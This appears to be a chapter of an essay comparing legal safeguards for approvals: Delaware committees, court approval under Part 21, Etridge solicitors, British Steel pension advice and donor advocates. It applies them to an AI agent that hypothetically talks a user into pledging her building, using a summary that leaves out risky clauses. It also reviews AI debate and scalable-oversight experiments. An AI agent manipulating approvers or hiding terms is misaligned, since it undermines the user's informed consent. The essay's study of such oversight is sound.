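Employees, spouses and pension savers are all free to ignore the advice they get. Leaving the decision to the person advised works less well for thousands of small stockholders, who can't easily negotiate as a group. Suppose a company's controlling stockholder, who can choose its board, wants the company to buy another business he owns. A high price would benefit him at the other stockholders' expense. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets the company give the decision to a special committee of directors with no stake in the deal.

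Section 144 of the Delaware Code sets the conditions. The committee must have at least two members, whom the board has found to be disinterested, and it must have the power to negotiate and to reject the deal. Its members must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If they approve the deal, its opponents can't win damages or have a court undo it on the ground that the controller or directors breached their duties to the company. A controller who doesn't use a committee gets the same protection if the disinterested stockholders approve the deal in an informed, uncoerced vote, or if it is fair to the company and its stockholders.

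The law demanded more before 2025. A controller then needed both a committee and a stockholder vote to avoid "entire fairness" review, in which a court examines the deal for itself. The Delaware Supreme Court had confirmed this rule in a case about the dating company Match Group, as Greco (2025) explains in *A Corporate Governance Solution to the Inefficiencies of Entire Fairness*. Greco accepts that this review helps police conflicts of interest, but points out that courts can rarely dismiss claims subject to it early, which makes them costly.

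Since the 2025 amendment, either approval has been enough for most deals. A deal that takes the company private still needs both, unless it is fair. The other stockholders typically lose their shares in these deals, so it makes sense to keep the stronger protection for them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment in February 2026.

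The amendment also made it harder to challenge a committee member's independence. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence standards, a court will presume that she is disinterested unless someone produces "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. Her nomination by the controller isn't enough by itself, though she may be reluctant to use her power to refuse if she feels she owes him her seat.

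### Approval by a judge

The strictest rule protects children and adults who lack the mental capacity to conduct a legal case. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 21*, from the civil court rules for England and Wales, makes any settlement of a claim by or against them invalid without the court's approval. A representative called a litigation friend, whose interests must not conflict with theirs, normally conducts the case. To settle, the litigation friend must give the judge the relevant medical and financial evidence and, except in very clear cases, a lawyer's opinion on the merits of the settlement.

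A 2023 amendment brought together these requirements, which had been scattered across the rules, according to Deka Chambers' *Changes to Part 21* (2023). According to Gordon-Saker's *Approval of Costs Settlements, Assessments Under CPR 46.4(2) and Deductions from Damages* (2025), the defendant normally pays the child's legal costs, though the litigation friend can sometimes recover part of the expense from the child's damages.

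The UK Supreme Court's *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014) shows how strict the rule is. In 1999, a motorcycle ridden by Mr Burgin hit Ms Dunhill as she crossed a road, causing a severe head injury. On the day of the trial in 2003, one of her witnesses failed to arrive, and she settled for £12,500. Burgin's lawyers later valued her claim at around £800,000, and her own lawyers valued it at more than £2 million.

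The Supreme Court set aside Dunhill's settlement with Burgin eleven years after it was made, because she had lacked the capacity to conduct her claim and no judge had checked whether the terms were proper. It did so even though she had a barrister, a trainee solicitor and a mental health advocate with her at court, the settlement had become a court order, and nobody suggested that Burgin knew, or should have known, that she lacked capacity. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, wrote that people in this position need protection "not only from themselves but also from their legal advisers".

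Burgin argued that Dunhill needed only enough capacity for the decision she actually faced, whether to accept £12,500 for the modest claim her lawyers had drafted. Lady Hale replied that, on this view, Dunhill would have had capacity because her lawyers advised her badly. With good advice, she would have brought a much larger claim, which everyone agreed she couldn't have managed. The court therefore judged her capacity by the claim she really had.

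An AI agent could create the same problem by reducing the 400 pages to a question simple enough for anyone to answer. Maria might understand the question perfectly and still not understand the deal. A test of whether her approval was informed should therefore be based on the contract rather than the agent's summary.

### Reasons for stricter rules

The size of the possible loss explains some of the differences between these rules. Small pension benefits can be exempt from the advice requirement, and Californians can decline a lawyer for most terms but not those about support. But a judge must approve even a small settlement for a child, so the child's inability to decide for herself matters more there than the amount.

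A conflict of interest can also make advice insufficient. In Delaware, the controller may influence the directors who would normally decide for the company. Better advice to those directors wouldn't remove that influence, so someone else needs the power to refuse. Irreversibility also matters, but mostly for timing. An employee can take back her signature for seven days, while a pension saver needs advice before transferring the money.

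Most of these rules depend on facts the stronger party can easily see, such as an employee's age or the type of benefit she is giving up. Incapacity is harder to see, which is why Burgin could settle in good faith and still be back in court years later. Whether someone is outmatched by an AI system can be just as hard to see, which is another reason to tie a rule for AI approvals to particular actions, such as pledging property.

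### Who bears the loss

Under five of the six rules, the stronger party bears the loss or legal risk if the protection is missing. For example, an employer may have paid for a promise it can't enforce, and a controlling stockholder may have to show that his deal was fair. Section 48 is the exception, because the pension saver's transfer still stands.

Putting the loss on the stronger party makes sense because that party can usually arrange the protection most easily. It also gives that party a reason to pay for advice, as British employers do. But the loss may fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Burgin's lawyers argued that people need to know when a dispute is over, and that Dunhill's lawyers should pay for their mistake. Dunhill's barrister answered that suing them was a poor substitute. Any damages would be reduced to reflect the chance that her original claim might have failed, and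 a court couldn't order regular payments for her future needs. Likewise, compensation from a careless solicitor wouldn't give Maria her building back.

If Maria's pledge were void for lack of advice, the supplier would lose its security, even if it did not know how the agent had persuaded her. The supplier could protect itself by asking her solicitor to confirm the advice before relying on the pledge, much as a bank does. When only a user's own files are at stake, it would be more natural for the developer to bear the loss.

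### Which rule fits Maria

Maria's same-day deadline is a reason to require a waiting period. A week like California's would give her time to find a solicitor and think about his advice, but she could lose the contract if the supplier's offer really does lapse tonight. The lawmakers had less reason to worry that a delay would lose the deal when writing rules for couples and employers, who can usually choose when to sign.

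She needs to have actually received advice on the 400 pages, as section 203 requires, because telling her to see a solicitor would do nothing if she ignored the suggestion. If the agent had talked her into the deal, she would also need the solicitor's opinion on whether the pledge is wise, which section 203 doesn't require.

The pledge is one dangerous term in a longer contract, like a support term in a premarital agreement. A rule could require a solicitor for the pledge alone and leave the rest of the contract in force if she signed without one. This would be less drastic than cancelling the whole contract, though the supplier might object that it had offered low prices only because of the pledge.

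The pledge would be hard to undo once the supplier had relied on it, so the agent should need proof of advice before it can sign, as with pension transfers. If the agent signed without that proof, the pledge would not have to stand, because the building would still be there and a court could refuse to let the supplier take it.

Maria does not need a judge's approval, because she is capable of running her own affairs. The case is harder if the agent's maker earns a fee from the supplier, because that creates a conflict of interest like the one in Delaware. But giving someone else the power to refuse would take a decision about Maria's own firm away from her. It would be better to tell her about the fee and make sure that her adviser has no connection with the agent's maker.

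The purchasing clerk has less reason to object to a veto, because she is spending her employer's money. Her company could let a colleague veto the largest purchases, as long as he doesn't report to the manager who wants the queue cleared.

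## How human advisers lose their independence

When the House of Lords decided that a wife should have a solicitor's advice before guaranteeing her husband's debts, it also had to decide whether her husband's solicitor could give it, as often happened in practice. Lord Nicholls saw that a wife may hold back when she talks to a solicitor who also acts for her husband, and that the solicitor may rank her interests lower, "perhaps unconsciously". He thought that courts might have seen fewer cases of incompetent advice if each wife had had her own solicitor.

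Lord Nicholls allowed the arrangement anyway, mainly because a separate solicitor would often add significantly to the husband's costs. Some wives would also rather talk to a family solicitor than to a stranger, and a solicitor who knows the couple may be able to advise her better. He relied on the solicitor's professional duties to deal with the risk. A solicitor advising the wife owes his duties on that matter to her alone. The solicitor must consider whether he has a conflict of interest, and stop acting for her if there is a real risk that other loyalties will inhibit his advice.

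Another speech in *Etridge* weakens the argument from cost. Lord Hobhouse quoted an instruction sheet that a National Westminster Bank manager was already using in 1988. Staff had to make sure that the solicitor who witnessed a guarantor's signature was not also acting for the borrower, though a partner of the borrower's solicitor could witness it. At least one large bank was therefore willing to ask for more separation than the House of Lords later required.

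The judges also had to decide who bears the loss when the advice is bad. One barrister argued that a solicitor who explains the documents at the bank's request is working for the bank, so the bank should answer for his mistakes. Lord Nicholls disagreed, because the bank neither knows nor controls what the solicitor tells the wife. Unless the bank knows, or ought to realise, that the solicitor hasn't done his job, it can assume that he has. It then keeps its security, and the wife's remedy is to sue the solicitor.

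The wives' lawyers called this system "a charade", but the judges did not adopt that as a finding. Three of the appeals had never gone to trial, so the wives' accounts in those cases were untested. Mrs Wallace, for example, said she spent three or four minutes with a solicitor the bank had instructed and signed where he told her to. But Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. Lord Hobhouse went further and wrote that the law had adopted "a fiction" to accommodate lenders. He expected the new steps to replace it with real advice if banks and solicitors followed them.

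### The parts of independence

The House of Lords treated independence mainly as a question of whom the solicitor is acting for. But a solicitor can have only one client in a transaction and still have reasons to please somebody else. An adviser's independence has at least five parts:

1. **Choice:** who selects the adviser?
2. **Payment:** who pays, and does the fee depend on what the adviser recommends?
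3. **Information:** who decides what the adviser sees?
4. **Repeat business:** who can send the adviser more work, or stop sending it?
5. **Accountability:** who can sue the adviser, and can they afford to?

Suppose Maria's agent recommends a solicitor, sends him its own summary of the contract, and will recommend him to other customers if this deal goes smoothly. Maria pays his bill and is his only client in the deal, but he depends on the agent for this job, for his information about the contract, and for future work.

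Advocate capture occurs when an advocate comes to serve, knowingly or not, the party it should protect the approver against. A failure in any of the five parts can start it, but some failures are more dangerous than others. British employers commonly pay for the advice their staff receive on settlements, and this does little harm if the adviser earns the same fee whatever he says. A fee paid only if the employee signs would be much worse.

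Capture differs from incompetence in that a captured solicitor's mistakes tend to favour the other side. An incompetent solicitor might miss a dangerous clause, but he might equally talk Maria out of a good contract. As Ms Thorne's case illustrates, a client's decision to ignore good advice doesn't show that her adviser was captured.

### Solicitors who advise wives

Belinda Fehlberg, a legal scholar, studied the experiences of English guarantors in a 1997 book, before *Etridge*. According to Maher and Puttick, she found that legal advice was usually a basic explanation of the main terms and often wasn't independent. Many wives who got good advice signed anyway for emotional reasons, such as wanting to preserve their marriage.

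Lovric and Millbank (2003) studied guarantors in New South Wales between 2000 and 2003 for *Darling, please sign this form*. They wanted evidence from outside the courts because most disputes over guarantees settle before a judge rules on them. They surveyed guarantors and were surprised by how few had received legal advice before signing. Maher and Puttick report similar findings from Lovric and Millbank's 2004 article. When wives did get advice, it tended to be perfunctory and partisan, and they had little time to think about it. Most solicitors saw their job as explaining the transaction and left the client to judge whether it was wise.

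Neither study tests the *Etridge* steps, since one predates them and the other took place in a country with different rules. The Australian project was also designed to find out how guarantors get into trouble, so its sample may contain more bad experiences than is typical.

*Commerce over Care* (Rowan, 2021), a doctoral thesis, provides the most direct evidence on what happened after *Etridge*. Rowan interviewed 28 solicitors in England. Twenty-two had advised guarantors, 14 had defended guarantors whose lenders were trying to take their property, and some had done both. No particular kind of solicitor specialises in advising guarantors, so she found the 22 advisers by writing to 237 solicitors in four fields, mostly near Birmingham (Rowan, 2025, *Commerce over care*, an article drawn from the same research). All but one of the 22 worked in commercial law, and all but one were men. A sample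 this small can't show how common a practice is across the country. The evidence also relies on what solicitors were willing to say about themselves, though they had little reason to make their work sound worse than it was.

#### Referrals

Under the *Etridge* steps, the wife names the solicitor she wants. But nineteen of the 22 advisers told Rowan that other people had sent them some of these clients. Seven had received clients directly from lenders, eight from colleagues in their own firm, and ten from outside solicitors, accountants or insolvency practitioners working for the lender or the borrower. The other three said that their clients always found them without a referral.

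Lenders had become stricter than the House of Lords about keeping the wife's solicitor formally separate from the other parties. Nine advisers said lenders would not accept advice from a solicitor who was already acting for the lender or the borrower, because the wife might later claim that the solicitor wasn't independent. So a lender could rule out the family solicitor a wife trusted and send her to a stranger who depended on the lender for work. Rowan calls this hypocritical. The practice deals with the conflict a court is most likely to notice but leaves the solicitor's commercial relationship with the lender intact.

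One solicitor gave up the work because he saw a massive conflict of interest in it. He told Rowan that the independence of the advice was "a complete myth", because if he warned a wife that her husband's plan for a business in chocolate-covered ants was a disaster, whoever had referred her would never send him another client. Another solicitor said he did these small jobs partly to help people who might later send him "more lucrative and more important instructions".

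Of the 19 solicitors who received referrals, 16 discussed them without any apparent concern for their independence. One acknowledged that his firm would earn two fees if he advised the wife while a colleague acted for the husband, but regarded himself as completely independent. He may have been sincere. Rowan cites psychologists who argue that self-interest affects judgement automatically, so professionals often don't notice it. If the psychologists are right, Lord Nicholls's request that solicitors examine their own conflicts is a weak safeguard.

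The interviews show that someone other than the client often controlled both the choice of adviser and the adviser's prospects of further work. They don't prove that referrals made the advice worse. Only one solicitor admitted that referrals had affected him, and Rowan didn't compare the advice given to referred clients with the advice given to those who had chosen their own solicitor.

#### Checklists and missing facts

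Lenders also tried to shape the advice itself. Of the 22 advisers, 17 said they worked from a checklist or guidelines the lender had sent them, and seven called these documents "instructions". One adviser had helped a bank write its checklist, which he described as "a bit of an idiot's guide".

Most of these solicitors gave this kind of advice only occasionally, so a checklist reminding them to explain that the wife could lose her home is useful. However, the lender decides what goes on the list. It has good reason to include everything that would stop her from disputing the guarantee later, but much less reason to include questions that might lead her to refuse, such as whether the business is likely to survive.

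Many solicitors also lacked the facts to answer such questions, although *Etridge* requires banks to supply them. Rowan asked 18 advisers about this. Four said they always received the required financial information, and four said they sometimes did. Eight of the remaining ten confirmed that they didn't receive information about the husband's existing debts. Without it, a solicitor can tell a wife that she will lose her home if the business fails but can't say much about how likely that is.

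One of the solicitors who received no such information routinely wrote to clients after the meeting, telling them to consider the borrower's financial position. Anyone who read the file later could easily conclude that he had discussed it with them. Maria's solicitor could create the same false impression if he relied on the agent's summary and then wrote that she should consider the contract as a whole.

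Time was often short too. One solicitor described a bank realising on a Wednesday that it needed advice for a deal completing on Friday. Explaining a document takes less time than learning about a client's finances and marriage, so time pressure from the lender moves solicitors towards the checklist even if nobody tells them to leave anything out.

#### Opinions on the deal

Rowan reports that 15 of the 22 solicitors said it wasn't their job to judge whether the client should sign. Five said they would advise against signing in a suitable case, but only two had ever done so.

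A solicitor who advises only a few wives may never meet a bad guarantee, so the low number doesn't prove capture. The fifteen solicitors who ruled out giving an opinion are more worrying, because a solicitor has to speak up only if he thinks a guarantee is against the wife's interests. If he never asks himself whether it is, he can avoid that duty without knowingly breaking it.

Rowan also asked 12 of the solicitors about a hypothetical client who seemed to understand the risks and signed the documents. A colleague then sees her visibly upset as she leaves the building with her husband. Seven solicitors said they would most likely confirm the advice to the lender without contacting her again. Several suggested that she might be crying for another reason, such as a dead dog or hay fever. That is possible, but they could easily phone her to check.

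The influence of lenders doesn't explain all of this behaviour. Rowan thinks many of the solicitors treated wives like their business clients, who usually want a lawyer to complete a deal without questioning it. Others seemed embarrassed by their clients' marriages. One solicitor said he would reassure the husband beforehand that he wasn't going to "talk the wife out of it". His wish to stay on good terms with the husband is enough to explain this, without any fee or referral. But before he had met his client alone, he had already promised to withhold part of his advice.

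#### The right to sue

Rowan asked ten solicitors who had defended guarantors whether they had ever sued the solicitor who gave the original advice. Only one had. His client said that her meeting with the original adviser had lasted ten minutes at most. The adviser had kept no note of it, which left him without a viable defence, and his insurers settled.

Most wives face more difficulty. By the time a lender tries to take the home, the couple have usually put all their money into the failed business and can't pay for a lawsuit. They may also have signed a document saying that they understood everything. One solicitor was reluctant to sue other solicitors because he thought the job was already hard enough.

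The eighth appeal in *Etridge* shows how hard it is to prove such a claim, because the people who most need advice often struggle to say afterwards what was missing from it. The wife had given an unlimited guarantee and charged a cottage she owned with her husband. She couldn't give reliable evidence about what her solicitor had told her, while he had his own note of the meeting, and she lost.

A solicitor in this position has little to fear from the wife, but a dissatisfied lender can send the next client to someone else.

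### British Steel pensions

A wife's solicitor usually earns a modest fee, but the advisers who helped members of the British Steel Pension Scheme give up their pensions often stood to earn much more.

In 2017, Tata Steel separated its British business from the scheme. Members had to choose between a new scheme with smaller annual increases and the Pension Protection Fund, which compensates members of failed schemes. They could instead give up their guaranteed income and transfer its cash value to a personal pension. Section 48 required anyone with benefits worth more than £30,000 to take independent advice before transferring, and required trustees to check that they had.

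A 2022 investigation by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that about 7,800 members transferred out, with pensions worth around £2.8 billion in total. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial advisers, reviewed a sample of the advice and judged 47% unsuitable and 21% suitable. The other files didn't contain enough information to tell.

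Many pension transfer advisers charged a contingent fee, which they earned only if the client transferred. An adviser charging 2% on a £300,000 pension would earn £6,000 if he recommended a transfer and the client went ahead, and nothing if he spent the same hours and told the client to stay. The regulator started from the assumption that most people are better off keeping a guaranteed pension, so the fee rewarded advisers for the recommendation it considered wrong for most clients.

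The fee probably wasn't the only cause. Members had a deadline, many of them distrusted their employer, and the cash sums on offer looked very large. Some advisers may also have been incompetent, but that alone wouldn't explain why so many errors favoured the option that earned the adviser a fee.

The trustees' check did little to help because it didn't cover the quality of the advice, so an adviser with a financial interest in the transfer could supply the proof that allowed it. Suing him afterwards wasn't always enough, because some firms collapsed and the industry's compensation scheme limits what each client can recover.

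In October 2020, the regulator banned contingent charging for most advice of this kind, with exceptions for people in serious ill health or financial hardship. Advisers must now charge the same whether or not they recommend a transfer. The best argument for contingent fees was that some people can't afford to pay for advice that tells them to do nothing, so the regulator introduced a shorter and cheaper service called abridged advice. It can end in a recommendation to keep the pension but not to transfer it.

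Abridged advice would be a good model for Maria. She could pay a small fee for a quick review of the contract, and the reviewer might advise her not to pledge the building. If the reviewer saw no obvious objection, Maria would still need full advice before the agent could sign. The quick review could therefore save her money, but it would not be enough to satisfy the rule.

### Living-donor advocates

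A healthy person who donates a kidney has an operation she doesn't medically need. The hospital has another patient who needs the organ, and the donor's family may hope she says yes. Since 2007, a federal rule has required American hospitals that perform living-donor transplants to provide an independent living donor advocate or a team of them.

The rule bars the donor's advocate from routinely taking part in transplant work. He must understand medical ethics and the pressure that families can put on a donor. He must also represent and advise her, and make sure that her decision is informed and free from coercion, which are the two purposes of independent advice.

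Yet the hospital that wants the transplant usually chooses and pays the donor's advocate and can dismiss him. Its staff also supply most of the medical facts he sees. By these measures, he is less independent than a solicitor a wife has found for herself. But he normally earns the same salary whether or not the donor goes ahead, which is an important advantage over many of the British Steel advisers.

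It is hard to tell how well the arrangement works. In a national survey of 120 advocates published in 2012, Jennifer Steel and colleagues found that advocates differed widely in their training, their duties and how they handled ethical problems. A donor can therefore infer little about the help they will get from the word "independent" in an advocate's job title. Advocates also can't report capture in a survey if they haven't noticed it in themselves, just as Rowan's solicitors may have misjudged their own independence.

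Hospitals also differ on whether an advocate can stop a donation. In some, his objection is enough, while in others the transplant team considers it and decides. The federal rule requires him both to protect the donor's interests and to respect her decision, and these duties conflict if a well-informed donor wants to take a risk that he thinks is foolish. The team may find it easy to ignore an advocate who has no veto, but a veto would let him prevent a competent adult from helping her brother.

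A donor can always refuse, though, and hospitals often make refusing easier. If she doesn't want her family to know she has changed her mind, the hospital can tell them only that she isn't a suitable donor. This protects her from the people who were pressing her, which a clear explanation of the risks wouldn't do.

A similar arrangement could help the purchasing clerk. If she fears her manager's reaction when she rejects a purchase, her advocate could return the request with a note saying only that it hasn't passed review. Maria needs this less because she can switch off her agent, but hiding her reasons for refusing would still help, since the agent couldn't write a new pitch around them.

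### When a weak advocate is worse than none

A weak advocate will sometimes notice a serious problem, but can still leave a person worse off than having no advocate, because even bad advice has a legal effect. Under *Etridge*, a wife who proves undue influence can escape the guarantee if she never saw a solicitor. If she saw a bad one, she usually loses that defence, even if the advice taught her nothing.

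Suppose an agent persuades 100 people to approve ruinous pledges, and a weak advocate would talk 30 of them out of it. Whether the advocate does more good than harm depends on what would have happened without him.

| Legal effect of approval | People bound with no advocate | People bound with the weak advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval always binds | 100 | 70 |
| Without advice, half can prove improper influence and escape | 50 | 70 |
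| Approval never binds without advice | 0 | 70 |

If approval always binds, any advocate is an improvement. Under the other two rules, this advocate leaves more people bound than before. In general, if advice makes approval final, an advocate helps only by stopping a larger share of bad deals than people could otherwise have escaped. The second row is roughly the position under *Etridge*, though probably far fewer than half of wives could afford to prove their case. The third row is the proposed rule for AI approvals, under which the advocate's quality matters most.

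The table leaves out good deals. If approval were never binding without advice, 100 people with sensible pledges would need an advocate before any supplier would trust them, and even a weak advocate would let them trade. A rule therefore can't avoid the problem just by making advocates rare, but it can stop treating advice as conclusive.

In *Alceon v Rose* (2015), the Supreme Court of New South Wales set aside an elderly woman's guarantee even though she had seen a lawyer (Carter Newell, *Independence and unconscionability*, 2015). The lawyer knew that the loan depended on the guarantee and didn't explain the acknowledgment of advice that she signed. According to the law firm McCabes, the court found that the lender had "undermined the protection it sought to provide itself" by encouraging that lawyer to advise her. A lender that helps choose a conflicted adviser shouldn't be able to rely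 on the result.

The same principle would give developers a reason to care about an advocate's independence. If the agent's maker selected Maria's solicitor, limited what he could read, or sent him regular work, his advice shouldn't make her approval valid. She could still use him and might learn something from him, but the maker couldn't use his signature to shift the loss to her.

The terms of a deal can also suggest that the advice was inadequate. Lord Hobhouse noted that all the guarantees in *Etridge* were unlimited, although banks had acknowledged that private guarantors rarely need to give unlimited ones. He thought a bank holding such a guarantee should ask itself how a properly advised wife could have signed it. Similarly, if Maria's pledge secures far more than her firm could ever owe under the contract, and her solicitor has confirmed that she was advised but proposed no limit,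 the supplier has reason to doubt the confirmation.

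## AI systems as advocates for the approver

Better rules on fees and referrals could make human advisers more independent, but not fast enough for most approvals. If the purchasing clerk handles 100 requests a day and a human adviser spends ten minutes on each, the adviser needs nearly 17 hours a day. Maria has only one decision to make, but a solicitor who receives 400 pages this afternoon is unlikely to finish reading them today.

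An agent may also outmatch human advisers. If Maria's solicitor questions the agent, it can influence him much as it influences her. His training may not protect him, since AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters. An AI advocate could read the whole contract in minutes, for much less than a solicitor charges, and it wouldn't get tired after a hundred requests.

### The advocate's work

On Maria's contract, an AI advocate would work through six steps:

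1. It gets the contract from the supplier and reads all 400 pages.
2. It tells Maria what pressing "approve" would do and the worst that could follow, which is losing the building.
3. It compares the contract with the agent's summary and lists what the summary left out. Suppose page 212 lets the supplier raise the firm's minimum order every year. The advocate shows her that clause.
4. It sets out her alternatives, such as paying a deposit, limiting how much the pledge secures, asking for another week, or saying no.
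5. It asks her to explain the deal in her own words and corrects anything she has misunderstood.
6. It gives her its opinion and its reasons, and leaves the decision to her. The agent learns only her answer.

A test of Maria's understanding is more useful when the advocate gives it than when the agent does. The advocate gains nothing if she passes, so it has no reason to coach her, and it can use her mistakes to decide what to explain again.

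On a routine order, the clerk's advocate might add one line, such as "This supplier charged 20% less in March", and save the full six-step process for large or unusual orders.

### Checkers and second opinions

An automated checker would be simpler than an advocate, and Anthropic's checker blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers refused. Checkers suit actions that almost any user would want to stop, such as deleting the wrong database. But whether to risk a building for lower prices depends on what Maria wants, and nothing in the contract settles that. If a checker allowed the pledge, the authority for it would have to come from whoever wrote the checker's rules, because Maria wouldn't have approved anything. An advocate leaves the decision with Maria, but she can ignore its advice, as Ms Thorne ignored her solicitor's.

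Maria could instead get a second opinion by pasting the agent's summary into another chatbot and asking whether the deal is good. The answer might be right, but the chatbot has no duty to find out what the summary omits. Its maker might have its own arrangement with the supplier, or even be the company that built the agent. An advocate would have to serve Maria's interests, and someone would be accountable if it didn't. The same language model could therefore provide a second opinion in one product and work as an advocate in another.

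### Agents that represent their users

The best-known proposal for loyal AI systems concerns agents in general. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) starts with the companies that already stand between people and what they look for online, such as Google in search and Amazon in shopping. It distinguishes a representative who acts for one side, such as a lawyer, from a go-between who deals with both. Today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and largely decide what the two sides can do.

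They argue that, by default, these companies or their challengers will also control the most popular AI agents. Such "platform agents" could steer purchases towards whoever pays the platform, and could manipulate users more easily because they would know them "like a close friend". The variant in which Maria's supplier pays the agent's maker a fee is a small example of what they fear.

Kapoor and colleagues want people to have "agent advocates" that act only in their users' interests. These would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, using capable models that no platform owns. Governments would have to provide public access to computing power and stop platforms from shutting the agents out. Each agent would carry credentials showing what tools it can use and who is accountable for it. The credentials might also certify that the agent has a duty to its user. Clearing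 houses would monitor transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

Unlike Maria's advocate, the agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues propose would act as well as advise. An agent advocate might find the supplier, negotiate the contract and then ask Maria to pledge the building. It would be on her side, but as the acting system it would still control what she saw, and it could still miss page 212. The proposal would make acting systems more loyal without giving the approver an independent check on them. But an independent company building Maria's advocate would need much of what Kapoor and colleagues ask for, including a good model that the agent's maker can't withdraw.

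They consider three counterarguments. One is that platform agents may never become a serious problem, because they could be too unreliable or expensive, websites could block them, or people might find them convenient. They reply that an alternative would be worth promoting even if only some of the predicted harms occurred. The doubt about reliability is weaker now that companies sell agents that write software and move money. Convenience is a better objection, because Maria probably chose her agent for its ease of use and may not look for an advocate unless a rule requires one.

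Another counterargument is that agent advocates aren't feasible. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system is loyal, companies that start out serving users may later stop doing so, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these obstacles are serious, but answer that agents can work across rival platforms, which weakens the incumbents' hold on users. That may help a new company find customers, but it doesn't show that the company's product is loyal.

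The remaining counterargument is that agent advocates would not solve other problems, such as criminal misuse, collusion between agents and job losses. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and defend the proposal only as a remedy for platform power.

### Duties of loyalty and care

A fiduciary is an agent, such as a lawyer or trustee, who has legal duties of loyalty and care to the person they act for, called the principal. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall and Shekman explain how to build AI systems for companies that owe such duties. The duties fall on the company that operates the system, so the principal can hold that company responsible.

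They justify fiduciary duties in two ways. The principal is vulnerable because she has entrusted the fiduciary with power and expertise. She also can't write a contract that covers every situation in advance. Maria couldn't list every kind of clause her advocate should warn her about, so she needs it to have a general duty to look after her.

Benthall and Shekman see fiduciary AI partly as a remedy for defective consent. Most people don't read the terms they accept online, and an AI system trained to maximise clicks can learn to word or present its requests so that people consent without understanding them, even if no designer intended this. A duty of loyalty would apply whatever terms the user had accepted.

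The design procedure begins with two non-technical questions: what activity the system is for and who its principals are. The designer then works out what is in the principals' interests and, if there are several principals, how to combine those interests. In this procedure, loyalty means aligning the system with the result, and care means following good practice in the field.

The question about principals is easy for Maria but hard for the purchasing clerk. An advocate loyal only to the clerk might tell her to reject any purchase she could be blamed for, which would be good for her but bad for her employer. It would make more sense for her advocate to help her do her job well and to be independent of both the agent and her manager.

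Assessing the principal's interests also carries a risk. A system that is confident about what is best for Maria could present the contract in whatever way leads her to that choice, and could treat this as loyalty. Benthall and Shekman's list of existing duties suggests a limit, because health care providers must obtain informed consent as part of their loyalty and care. An advocate should similarly protect Maria's ability to decide for herself as one of her interests.

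### Early experiments with debate

The closest evidence on whether an AI advocate would help people decide well comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. In a typical experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question that the AI systems understand better than the judge does. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer the researchers assigned, and the judge can question it. In most experiments, the assigned answer is wrong half the time.

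The single adviser in consultancy tries to win whether or not it is right, so it resembles an agent seeking approval and has little in common with a loyal advocate. Comparing consultancy with debate therefore shows roughly what Maria would gain if somebody argued against her agent.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested how well judges could answer questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. AI systems that had the full text advised the judges and could show them verified quotations. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate between AI systems. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

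The researchers also selected the AI systems' most persuasive arguments and tested them on AI judges. In debates, greater persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, because it helped the side with the right answer more. When the judges heard from only one adviser, greater persuasiveness made them less accurate. If this applies to people, a more persuasive agent is more dangerous to an approver who has no one to argue against it.

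Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics and science questions, with AI systems as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than the judge answering alone. When only the debaters had the source text, debate helped, though the judge did better still when it could read the text itself.

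In other cases, the AI system argued for the answer it preferred, as an honest adviser would. The judges found a single adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were much better at noticing when it was wrong, but slightly worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

### People as judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have tested debate on people who start with mistaken beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they talked to a single adviser.

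That small overall change combines two large effects. Calculated from the detailed results, the share of people who ended up right was about 84% when the single adviser was right, but only 37% when it was wrong. Half of those who were right at first and then met an adviser who argued for the wrong answer changed their minds.

These figures also suggest when a single adviser would be better than a debate. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability *p*, their accuracy would be:

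0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

People's accuracy exceeds the 70% they reached with debate once *p*, the chance that the adviser is right, is above about 0.7. An adviser who is right half the time is a poor guide, but one who is right 90% of the time would bring people to about 79%. Real people might trust an adviser with a good record even more, which would help them when the adviser was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

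*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested an adviser near that break-even point. In the study, 192 people answered questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could chat with a model whose own answer was right for three questions in four, and they knew it was right most of the time. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This group reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for those who only chatted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong, but neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave.

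*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had reported a more hopeful result. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant did much better than either the assistant or the people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant did worse. They suspect that much of the benefit came from people who answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. That strategy wouldn't help Maria, who knows little about security clauses.

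The largest recent study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues. In five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known technologies, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which isn't much better than chance, while a single adviser left accuracy about the same. However, the debate group had started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct.

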